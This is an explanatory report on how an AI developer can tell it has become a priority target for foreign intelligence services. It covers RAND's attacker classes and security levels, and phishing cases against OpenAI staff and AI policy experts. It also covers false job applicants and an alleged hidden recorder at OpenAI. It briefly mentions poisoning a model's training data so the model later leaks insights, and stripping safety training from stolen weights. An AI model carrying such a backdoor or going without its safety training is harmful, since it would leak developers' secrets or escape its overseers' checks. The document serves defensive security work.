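# Signs that an AI developer has become a priority intelligence target

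## What makes a developer a priority target, and how security levels are defined

Governments have long used their intelligence services to get technology that they could not buy or could not build in time. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, now hold such technology, and foreign services try to steal it. Their efforts range from deceptive emails sent to thousands of firms to operations against a single company that last for years. A developer becomes a priority target when an intelligence service is willing to commit its best people, its rarest tools and years of effort to an operation against it.

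Defences that stop a routine intelligence operation may fail against one aimed at a priority target, and the strongest defences take years to build. No intelligence service tells a company where it ranks, so the company has to work this out from what its own staff observe and what governments and other firms pass on.

### What a developer holds

The best-known target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, singled them out because they condense everything expensive about training (computing power, data, research) into a file. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay. Running a stolen model takes only some hardware and the model's architecture, which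 the weights may reveal. The cost was then estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The original developer cannot monitor what the stolen copy does, and Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, noted that the new owner can also remove its safety training.

Stolen research methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide a single model that is ready to use. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call these methods "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems materially better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a state with too few chips could make up some of the shortfall with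 stolen methods. It would still need chips, data and engineers of its own. A country with strong laboratories and scarce hardware therefore probably has good reason to steal insights, while a country with no serious AI industry would probably gain more from a finished model.

Plans and customer data get less attention. A developer's plans (what it will train next, when, and on which chips) would show a rival state how far behind it is and where it might disrupt the developer's work. Customer data can attract an intelligence service for reasons unrelated to AI. The Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of staff at a Chinese hacking company alleges that in 2017 a Chinese police officer had the company search data stolen from a New York newspaper's website for readers inside China, to help the police find dissidents. A chatbot provider has much more information about its users than which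 website they visited.

States may also target a developer to sabotage its models. Thiergart argues that rival states' incentive to do this will rise steeply once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, because the side that loses even a few weeks may never catch up. If that is right, a country whose models already match its rival's would still want access to the rival's systems.

### How a government's wishes become tasks, staff and budget

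Intelligence officers mostly work on targets that others choose. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a public directive of January 2021, outlines the procedure in the United States. The President and the National Security Advisor determine the top tier of priorities. Departments and agencies submit their own requests, and a senior expert on each topic decides between them. Agencies then tag their collection requirements and analysis programmes with the codes of the priorities they serve, and the same priorities inform budgets and the allocation of collectors and analysts. The Director of National Intelligence can also change a priority between routine reviews to deal with an emerging issue. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls this framework perhaps the most important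 administrative tool in American intelligence.

According to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*, a study from the 1980s, a Soviet body known by its Russian initials as the VPK took requests from the defence ministries and drew up a ranked list of Western technologies and equipment to acquire. The National Academies report that the Soviets satisfied more than 3,500 specific requirements for 12 industrial ministries between 1976 and 1980, or about 700 a year. A Western firm whose product was on that list was certainly a target, but hardly a priority target in the sense used here.

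The part of China's system that American prosecutors have exposed looks more like a market. In March 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against twelve Chinese nationals, including police officers and employees of a private hacking company, i-Soon (Associated Press, 2025). The company had more than 100 employees at times. Prosecutors allege that it sold to at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Officers ordered some of these break-ins, while i-Soon carried out others on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer among bureaus that sometimes operated independently of one another.

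According to the Department of Justice indictment, i-Soon staff got into the mail server of a large American religious organisation, with access to about 200 addresses, and offered the inboxes for sale. At least one agency responded with further interest and direction, so the tasking came after the access. A developer that finds a state-linked contractor in its email therefore knows that somebody thought the email would sell, but not yet that a government has made the company a priority target, though a successful sale could help to make it one.

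### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the measure of attacks that discussions of AI security generally use to judge how much protection is enough. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to thwart it.

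| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: likely thwarts most such efforts |
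| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies and physical-entry specialists | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: likely thwarts most standard operations |
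| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations |

The wording of the last column weakens towards the bottom, and deliberately so. Nobody promises that SL5 works.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and commercial security products. At SL2 the developer applies industry best practice everywhere and keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, but does not yet plan for insiders who misuse their legitimate access. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and requires those people to work through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 the developer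 no longer relies on software at critical points and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. It also vets its investors. SL5 puts the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world, with protection equivalent to US government requirements for top-secret material. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

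In 2024 it also judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching that level would take help from the national security community. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps some SL4 work at the most advanced. This was a personal estimate, and developers do not publish the information needed to confirm it.

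The experts also disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between these views and are not as precise as engineering tolerances.

### The same attacker at two levels of priority

RAND classifies operations, so a single group can appear in more than one class. A low-priority attack by a capable hacker group counts as OC2, while a serious effort by the same group may count as OC3. The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, both describe operations by leading state services. OC4 covers their standard operations, and the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers the handful they care about most.

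The budget ceiling for a single top-priority operation is $1 billion, enough to pay for a hundred standard operations at their own ceiling. Moving one developer to the top of the list therefore means giving up many other operations, even if the money is spread over several years. That is why such operations are rare and why a company should take seriously any evidence that it is the target of one.

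Intelligence services ration their use of software flaws as well as their money. States invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software because they can use the same flaw in many operations. But each use carries some risk that a defender will notice the flaw and that it will stop working everywhere. A service may take that risk for a priority target, but it has good reason not to for an ordinary company.

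Suppose a developer has reached SL4, and a foreign service has been running standard operations against it without success. The service's government then decides that it badly needs the developer's next model. The attackers' skills and the developer's defences are the same as they were the week before, but the team can now grow from a hundred people towards a thousand, the deadline can move from one year to several, and officers can use tools and contacts that their superiors had held back. RAND did not design SL4 to withstand such an operation, so the government's decision alone has made the developer's security inadequate.

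This argument has limits because OC5 also assumes expertise years ahead of what is publicly known and access built up over decades, which a government cannot create by order. Only a few states already have both. Many intelligence agencies can manage OC4 at most, and a change of priority would make them put in more effort without enabling them to run an OC5 operation. The classes are also thresholds on a continuum, so a developer may well face an operation between the two, with three hundred people and a matching budget, for example.

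RAND's feasibility scores suggest which methods of attack would show that a developer has become a higher priority. The experts rated each method against an average technology company with basic security, from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The ratings reflect both the attacker's ability to succeed and its willingness to accept the cost and risk. Social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) and finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) already score 5 at OC4, so they cannot go higher. Four other methods rise from 3 to 5 between OC4 and OC5: getting an agent hired as an employee, putting pressure on the developer through another organisation, obtaining access that the developer itself approves, and getting past physical access controls. Reaching computers that have no network connection rises from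 2 to 4.

If those judgements are roughly right, a good phishing email is weak evidence that a developer is a priority, because an intelligence service will send one whether or not it is. Methods that take patience and risk are stronger evidence. But the scores are rounded expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about these human and physical methods.

### Research insights and the people who carry them

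The 2024 framework is designed to protect model weights. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. Research insights don't have the protection of size. Participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to give away in an overheard phone call or in small talk at a party.

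Their study applies the framework to insights. It keeps the five attacker classes, lists 44 attack vectors, compared with 38 for weights in the earlier report, and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Six of the vectors are specific to insights. One is a technical attack that poisons a model's training data so that the model later leaks what it has learned. The other five involve watching, listening to or talking to people. They include reading over a researcher's shoulder, approaching former employees, and elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation).

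The defences follow from this. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, and departing staff go through a structured exit. At ISL3, they divide the research into formal compartments, and the developer also monitors employees' behaviour on company systems. At ISL4, the developer restricts foreign travel, requires staff to report relationships, and soundproofs rooms. At ISL5, it uses government-style vetting, bans remote work on the protected insights, and provides living quarters on site. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the more elaborate physical measures were worth the money, while those with an intelligence background mostly thought them essential against a state.

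A developer can reasonably choose different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. But an employee of such a company could still reveal a training method in conversation with an outsider, even if the company's network logs had shown no sign of intrusion for years. What its security team learns about approaches to staff is therefore as important as what it learns about its servers.

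The 20 experts consulted in 2025 ranked human intelligence as the top threat, but they also rated several ways of exploiting people, including social engineering and the use of former employees, as feasible for every class of attacker down to OC1. A competitor, a journalist or an amateur can ask a researcher a probing question. An approach to an employee is therefore good reason to worry about insights, but on its own it is weak evidence that a state has made the company a priority. The resources and patience behind the approach are better evidence.

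### Indicators: early and late, sector-wide and company-specific

An indicator is an observation that is more likely if a developer is a priority target than if it is not. Many alarming observations do not meet this definition. If every large technology firm receives a certain kind of email, receiving it is not evidence that a developer is a priority target. State sponsorship is not conclusive either, because i-Soon's price for an inbox, $10,000 to $75,000, is well within the budget of a criminal gang on RAND's scale. Indicators also differ in strength, which a likelihood ratio can express as a number.

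The signs also differ in timing. Early signs appear while an intelligence service is still choosing targets and preparing, such as when someone maps a research team's staff or tests which suppliers have access to the data centre. These signs leave time to act, but most have innocent or trivial explanations. Late signs, such as files turning up where they should not be or prosecutors bringing charges, appear after the service has got in or taken something. They are much harder to explain away, but the weights may already have been stolen.

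The delay can last years. The Department of Justice indictment dates i-Soon's first attack on the New York newspaper to December 2016, and the public learned of the charges in March 2025. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of late signs is therefore only modest reassurance for a developer.

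Signs also differ in whether they concern the whole sector or one company. Sector-wide signs, such as a campaign that hits a dozen AI companies or a public warning to the industry, suggest that AI has become a higher priority for some government. Company-specific signs suggest that the government has written a requirement naming one firm. An attacker who knows the internal name of an unreleased project, for example, has researched that company. Sector-wide signs should slightly raise every developer's estimate of the chance that it is a priority target, but they don't show that any particular developer is one. A developer that treats them as proof will be permanently on alert.

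Five kinds of evidence can serve as indicators:

- **Phishing and impersonation aimed at staff.** This is usually early evidence. It becomes company-specific in the case of spear phishing, deceptive messages written for particular, chosen people.
- **Approaches to the developer's people.** These run from a recruiter's first message, through false job applicants, to an insider whom colleagues catch copying files.
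- **Abuse of the developer's own accounts.** The main example is illicit distillation, in which someone trains one model on the outputs of another and gathers those outputs against the provider's rules. The evidence sits in the developer's own logs.
- **Reconnaissance and intrusion against infrastructure and suppliers.** A scan of public servers is early and nearly worthless as a sign. A foothold at a supplier that serves only a few AI companies is later and far more telling.
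- **Government warnings and private notifications.** A published advisory speaks to the sector. A private call to one company's head of security may draw on intelligence that the company could never have collected itself.

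## Phishing and impersonation aimed at staff

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a malicious file or enter their password on a fake website. Large companies receive such messages every day, so a developer learns little from them unless the sender has chosen a few of its employees and written to them about their work. Hackers with apparent links to China targeted OpenAI employees this way in 2024, and the public learned of it in two stages, five months apart.

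### SweetSpecter and OpenAI

In May 2024 Proofpoint, an American email security company, spotted emails with an attachment called "some problems.zip". According to Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, the sender appeared to have written to fewer than ten people, all with a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) pointed out that phishing this precise and limited is rare.

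The sender used a free email account, posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool, and wanted to reach "technical personnel". Anyone who clicked the shortcut in the zip file would have seen a harmless document while a script installed SugarGh0st in the background. SugarGh0st is a remote access trojan, malware that lets an outsider control a computer, record what its user types and copy files.

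Proofpoint called the senders UNK_SweetSpecter. The prefix marks a group that its analysts have not observed often enough to give a permanent number. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an old trojan that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use, and analysts at Cisco, the network equipment maker, had suggested that SugarGh0st's operators worked in Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces of the language in the group's earlier campaigns, but no other evidence of who the senders were. It thought they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

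That October, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reported that a "credible source" had warned the company in May, after the source's security team saw the emails going to OpenAI employees. OpenAI did not identify the source, but it credited Proofpoint for a picture of the email, and the attachment had the same file name as the one in Proofpoint's report. The unnamed organisation in that report was therefore almost certainly OpenAI.

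The emails went to both corporate and personal accounts. The sender asked for help with ChatGPT, and the decoy document listed plausible ChatGPT error messages. OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had stopped the messages before they reached any corporate inbox. Fortune (2024) reported the attempt as unsuccessful, but OpenAI did not explain what happened to the messages sent to personal accounts, which a company's own filters do not cover.

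OpenAI understood this to be the first time anyone had publicly identified an American AI company as a SweetSpecter target. Earlier reports described the group targeting political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. It may have targeted American AI companies before without this being reported, since RAND's experts knew of many state attacks that had never become public.

### One target among several

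The case is good evidence that somebody chose those employees. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI was a priority target.

While the group was emailing OpenAI's staff, it was also phishing governments around the world, and Proofpoint had previously seen it target an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team, collected samples from SugarGh0st campaigns that included a conference registration form and the abstract of a research paper as bait. The malware is therefore not evidence of an interest in AI, which has to be inferred from who received the emails and what they were about.

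The tools were also basic. The shortcut file was nearly identical to samples that Cisco had published six months earlier, so a defender who had read Cisco's report would have known what to look for. The campaign would probably rate no higher than OC2 on RAND's scale. A service that ranked OpenAI among its top targets would have had better tools available.

Cheap malware does little to show how high a priority OpenAI was, because one would expect it both in a low-priority operation and at the start of a high-priority one. Proofpoint itself observed that hackers who choose their targets very carefully may still use off-the-shelf tools to get in. This makes sense for a service that rations its best tools, since it has no need to use an unknown software flaw against a company if one engineer there opens the zip file. An expensive tool would have been much stronger evidence that OpenAI was a high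 priority.

Proofpoint also suggested a motive. Reuters reported on 8 May 2024 that the US government was working to limit Chinese access to generative AI, and Proofpoint thought hackers might target people with inside knowledge if legal access closed. But Proofpoint first saw the attachment that same day, so the Reuters story is very unlikely to have prompted the emails, though the hackers may have expected the restrictions.

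A developer also should not count the two accounts as separate attributions. OpenAI called SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary" and relied on an outside source's assessment to link the group to a set of ChatGPT accounts. The public case for a Chinese connection may well be right, but it still consists mainly of language traces and a family of malware.

### When hackers borrow an employee's name

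In February 2026, someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The sender asked for feedback on the US military's use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, a very controversial subject at the time. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, reports that the email came from a group that Proofpoint tracks as TA419 and describes as China-aligned. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), published on 1 October, was the first public report on the group.

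TA419's main campaign began on 8 July, when it started emailing AI policy specialists while posing as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office. It later posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who specialises in foreign policy. Mascellino (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that the emails invited recipients to join an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate committee's report on AI export controls.

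These first messages contained nothing malicious, so a filter that looks for bad links or attachments would have found nothing to block. Only people who replied received a link, which led through several redirects to a fake sign-in page for Microsoft's OneDrive. The page relayed whatever the victim typed to the real Microsoft service. When the victim entered a password and a one-time code, Microsoft accepted both, and the hackers copied the session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser signed in. They also set the page to tick "Keep me signed in" automatically so that the stolen session would last longer.

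Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations. It did not name them, saying only that they included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Reuters independently found one of them, Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a centre on media, technology and democracy. AsiaOne published the Reuters story as *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Engler thought the invitation from "Parker" was slightly off, asked others in the field, and realised it came from an impostor. Proofpoint did not say whether any of the other targets had been deceived.

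Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which matched the known interests of Chinese intelligence. It did not link the campaign directly to the Chinese government, and China has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage. If analysts attribute a campaign to China partly because China would be interested in the victims, they cannot then use the attribution as new evidence of that interest. The malware and infrastructure don't have this problem, so the attribution has to rest mostly on them.

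*Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes phishing recipients at universities, think tanks and law firms, but none at AI companies. Its headline could easily lead a developer to count the phishing as an attack on the AI industry.

The hackers used Anthropic's name because an analyst would answer it. They needed only public information about one employee and some awareness of the argument over military use. They did not have to touch Anthropic's systems or write to anyone who worked there, so Anthropic's own email logs would probably have contained no trace of the attack. Hackers had used a congressman's name in the same way a year earlier. In July 2025, according to SecurityWeek, they posed as John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and asked for comments on draft sanctions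 legislation. Moolenaar's name got recipients to read the message, which was meant to give the hackers access to their computers.

Proofpoint interpreted the 2026 targeting as "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". This fits TA419's earlier activity. Since at least April 2025, the group had been trying to steal passwords from staff at American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms, with a focus on defence, energy and foreign policy. It appears to have since added AI to those policy subjects.

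A developer should still want to know about such an email. People who advise governments on AI also correspond with AI companies, and their mailboxes may contain a developer's unpublished views or plans. An attacker could also use a hijacked think tank account to email the developer's staff, who would recognise the name and address. Neither possibility shows that TA419 was trying to reach Anthropic. Emails from the false Anthropic employee to real Anthropic staff would have been much stronger evidence of that.

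Evidence about developers' own staff is harder to find, partly because few accounts name the company. Google wrote in a quarterly threat report that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" actors, meaning skilled and usually state-backed hackers. That is mildly reassuring about products, but it does not cover the people who build them. Developers have also caught state-linked phishing groups using their models against others, as when OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that showed signs of interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

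### Mass phishing under AI brands

A famous brand attracts impostors who have no interest in the company behind it. In June 2026, Microsoft described phishing campaigns that used the names of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft Copilot as bait. In one, senders seeking credit card numbers told people in Switzerland, Austria and South Africa to update their payment details or lose ChatGPT Plus. They sent as many as 100,000 of these emails in a single day.

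Over three days in April, another campaign sent more than 2,000 organisations emails that claimed to be from "Anthropic Teams". The emails said the recipient's Claude account had broken the rules and offered an appeal through an attached form. More than half of the targeting was in the information technology sector, so an AI developer's staff could easily have received one. An email that reached Anthropic would have been part of this mass campaign, but the company's security team might have mistaken it for an attack on Anthropic because it misused the company's name.

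A rise in emails that misuse a developer's brand may mean only that the developer has just released a popular model, because the people who run these campaigns follow the news. On 24 April 2026, within hours of DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, someone set up a fake DeepSeek page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and offered an installer that contained password-stealing malware. Microsoft found the same malware under names that imitated GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Kimi and several others. It stressed that none of this involved a compromise of the AI companies.

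The phishing technique is no more useful than the impersonated brand for telling whether a developer is a priority intelligence target. Microsoft's analysts could not load the last page of the Claude campaign, but they concluded from its infrastructure that it probably led to a Microsoft sign-in page that intercepted the victim's session. TA419 used much the same technique against the handful of policy experts it targeted. It adapted Frameless BitB, an open-source tool that anyone can download.

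However, a high-volume phishing campaign can still come from a state. Microsoft expects both governments and criminals to keep using AI-themed lures. *Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes a wide-ranging phishing campaign against Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists abroad and the journalists who cover them. The attackers frequently reused web domains and false identities for different targets, and Proofpoint had seen their infrastructure in attacks on others of interest to the Chinese government. When a state sends phishing emails widely and carelessly, recipients learn that they belong to a category it cares about, but they learn little about how high a priority they are.

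### How to recognise deliberate selection

The number of recipients is the easiest thing to measure. SweetSpecter's email reached fewer than ten people and TA419 targeted fewer than ten, while the ChatGPT payment scam sent 100,000 emails a day. The two small counts are minimums, because a security company counts only what it can see. Criminals also send small batches when they want a particular person to approve a payment, so the next thing to check is who received the emails. Emails to three people in accounts payable suggest a thief who wants money, but that motive is difficult to reconcile with emails to three people who work on the same unreleased model.

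SweetSpecter showed little knowledge of its recipients' work. Almost all the addresses in its campaigns appeared to be publicly available, a complaint about ChatGPT could have gone to nearly anyone at OpenAI, and the wish to reach technical staff may mean that the sender was unsure who they were. TA419 showed more knowledge by matching each false identity to a subject on which the recipient was an expert. Neither group is known to have used information it could not have found online. An email that mentioned an unannounced change of manager would be far more worrying, because the sender would already have had a source inside the company or access to its systems.

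Phishing sent to employees' personal accounts can be a good sign that an attacker has deliberately targeted the developer. A single phishing email to a private account means little, because private addresses circulate in stolen databases and everyone receives junk at them. In OpenAI's case, the same campaign went to both corporate and personal accounts of its employees. To do that on purpose, an attacker has to work out which private address belongs to which employee. Using personal accounts also helps the attacker, because the message avoids the company's filters and may be opened on a computer that the company does not monitor.

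Persistence after a failure is probably the most informative of these features, and the one with the least public evidence. An intelligence officer told to get into one company has a reason to try the same people again with a better story, while a criminal with a hundred thousand addresses has no reason to go back to the ten people who ignored him. OpenAI described a single round of emails in 2024. TA419 changed identities between February and July, and again during the July campaign, and Proofpoint expects it to continue. But because the recipients are mostly anonymous, outsiders can tell only that the group came back to the same field. A developer that keeps records can check whether the same employees are targeted repeatedly.

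These features are stronger evidence when they appear together. If one research team received a dozen emails at their work and personal addresses, and a month later someone tried a different approach on the same people, it would be hard to explain as chance. But it would show only that someone had singled out the team, and that could be an unscrupulous competitor rather than an intelligence service.

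### Why the known attempts are mostly failures

OpenAI could describe the emails to its staff because someone outside the company had noticed them and its filters had caught those sent to corporate accounts. Engler became suspicious of the false invitation, which is why he could describe it. If he had signed in, he would have seen a login and code request very close to Microsoft's normal ones, and he might not have suspected anything. TA419 had been active for about a year and a half before anyone published a report on it.

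A developer can learn from phishing records whom an attacker wanted to reach, but much less about whether the attacker succeeded with anyone else. The number of recorded attempts also rises when a developer installs a better filter or encourages its staff to report odd messages, even if nobody is trying any harder to attack it.

The recipients' names are the most useful part of a failed phishing attempt, and a developer loses them if its filter deletes the message and keeps no record. It cannot monitor employees' private accounts, so it also needs them to report approaches made there, which they may be embarrassed to do. According to Mascellino, Proofpoint advised likely targets to treat unexpected messages about their own subject as a possible first step in an attack, and to check with the supposed sender by some other means. An employee who does this and reports the message gives the security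 team the recipient's name, a date and a false identity to compare with the next attempt. Whether or not anyone opened the attachment, if five of the next six recipients come from the same research group, the developer knows which project somebody is after.

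## Recruitment approaches, false applicants and insiders

If phishing a developer's researchers fails, an intelligence service can try to recruit an employee or get its own person hired. It then doesn't need to break in, because the developer gives the insider a laptop, a password and a door badge. This is why RAND puts a lone insider in the same class, OC3, as a criminal syndicate.

Most of the public evidence comes from American courts. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets, and in October prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Neither case has yet shown that a foreign government sent or directed the insider.

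### Routes to an insider

An intelligence officer usually cultivates an employee slowly and rarely starts by asking for a secret. He may pose as a consultant, an investor or an academic, and pay for a talk or a short report on something public. He then asks for something slightly less public and pays slightly more. By the time a request is plainly improper, the employee has taken the money several times and has something to hide.

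Nearly all recruitment approaches happen on private phones, at conferences or over dinner, so the developer depends on staff to report them. A single report is weak evidence of targeting, because recruiters, investors and journalists contact AI researchers all the time. If four people on one team have heard from the same unknown consultancy, or from four consultancies asking the same question, someone is probably contacting the team systematically. That could still be a hedge fund rather than an intelligence service, since investors also pay to talk to people inside technology companies.

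Some governments recruit AI talent openly, offering salaries, laboratories and money for start-ups. Accepting such an offer is usually legal, but recruits may take the developer's files with them, either because the new employer expects it or because they think the files will make them more valuable to the employer. An undeclared second job or a company registered abroad would be a warning sign, but neither will show up in the developer's own systems. Its logs may show an employee copying files at a faster rate before resigning, although people also do this to keep samples of their work.

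Pressure on existing employees is the hardest recruitment method to detect. A government can threaten an employee's relatives who live under its control. It can also delay renewing the passport that an employee needs to work in the United States on a visa. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff after they join. An employee under such pressure may not have done anything wrong yet, and has strong reasons to keep quiet. The developer might notice a sudden trip home or a request for access that the job does not require, but either could have an innocent explanation, such as a sick parent or curiosity.

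The employee is therefore the only good source, and will come forward only if he expects help. A developer that watches everyone from certain countries would discourage the people most exposed to this pressure from reporting it. Nationality is also a very poor indicator of spying, because a large part of the industry's workforce comes from those countries and the great majority of them are not spies.

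An applicant with a false identity leaves much better evidence, and does so before he has access to anything. The developer has his CV, identity documents, references and perhaps a video of the interview. It can check whether the person who turns up for work is the one it interviewed, and whether he asks for his laptop to be sent to an address unconnected to him.

RAND's experts thought getting an agent hired was much more feasible in a top-priority operation than in a standard one. Confirmation that a foreign intelligence service had placed its own officer in a research team would therefore be strong evidence that the developer was a priority target. But a developer usually learns that an applicant lied about his identity without learning who he was working for.

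### False applicants at Anthropic

The plainest public statement by a developer on this subject is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October for its initial public offering. Constantin quotes Anthropic as telling investors that it had been, and expected to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".

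Lawyers use the risk section of a prospectus to list anything that might hurt the share price, so the prediction is weak evidence. The statement about the past is stronger evidence because investors can sue a company that misstates a fact in its prospectus. It is therefore reasonable to believe that people have applied to Anthropic under false names.

The quoted sentence omits how many applicants there were, what jobs they wanted, which country they came from and whether Anthropic hired any of them. The word "targeted" could loosely describe someone who sent the same invented CV to two hundred technology companies, so it doesn't establish that the applicants singled Anthropic out.

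Many false applicants at other companies have been North Koreans seeking wages. In May 2022 the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned that North Korea had sent thousands of skilled IT workers abroad, who took remote jobs with foreign companies while pretending to be from other countries. The North Korean government keeps most of what they earn. In some schemes, an accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so that the worker seems to be logging in from an American address.

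This scheme would bring false applicants to a frontier developer even if no intelligence service were interested in its models, because the company pays very high salaries, employs many programmers and is famous. Other applicants commit ordinary fraud by hiding a second full-time job or paying someone more capable to take the interview. False applicants are therefore common at technology companies that hire remotely, and their presence alone is weak evidence that a developer has become a priority target.

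The details of a false application can help show whether the applicant is after wages or the developer's research. Someone after wages will want to work remotely, will take almost any programming job, and has probably sent the same photograph or employment history to other companies. An agent after research would care a great deal about which team he joined, and might accept a lower salary or regular office attendance to join it. If several false applicants in a row applied only to the team that stores the model weights, wages would start to seem a less likely motive. A developer can compare applications this way only if recruiters keep the rejected ones and tell the security team about them.

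Both explanations can be true of the same person. According to the 2022 warning, some North Korean workers had used their access to help their government's hackers, and in January 2025 the FBI warned that some had copied employers' code and demanded money for it. A worker sent to earn a salary could receive new instructions once his superiors learned where he worked. This resembles i-Soon's trade in inboxes, where the access came before the government's interest. A developer that finds such a worker on its payroll should treat the discovery as a serious breach, even though it is weak evidence that the company was already a priority target.

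Identity checks also can't detect an agent who applies under their real identity. For a top-priority operation, an intelligence service would do better to send someone with a real name, a real doctorate and a clean record, perhaps a person it recruited years earlier. The number of false applicants a developer catches may therefore change with the scale of the North Korean scheme, or with the quality of the developer's own checks, while the developer learns nothing about the agents it would most want to find.

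### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint, OpenAI determined that the device had been hidden in toilet paper and installed about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. On 9 October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. He has not stood trial and is presumed innocent.

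*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes how investigators connected the device to Alfozan. The room had no camera when the device was placed there, but cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded him near the room about half a dozen times in September. He had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), prosecutors say that he entered on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. They also say that he left a bag in another room that day, and that OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

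Prosecutors allege that he prepared before 28 September by repeatedly using a workplace productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's building addresses and its meeting rooms, including their capacity and calendars. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint also cites chatbot prompts about building a recorder.

He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and ABC News reported that their complaint did not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. The FBI director, Kash Patel, said the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". Neither accused Saudi Arabia of ordering the recording.

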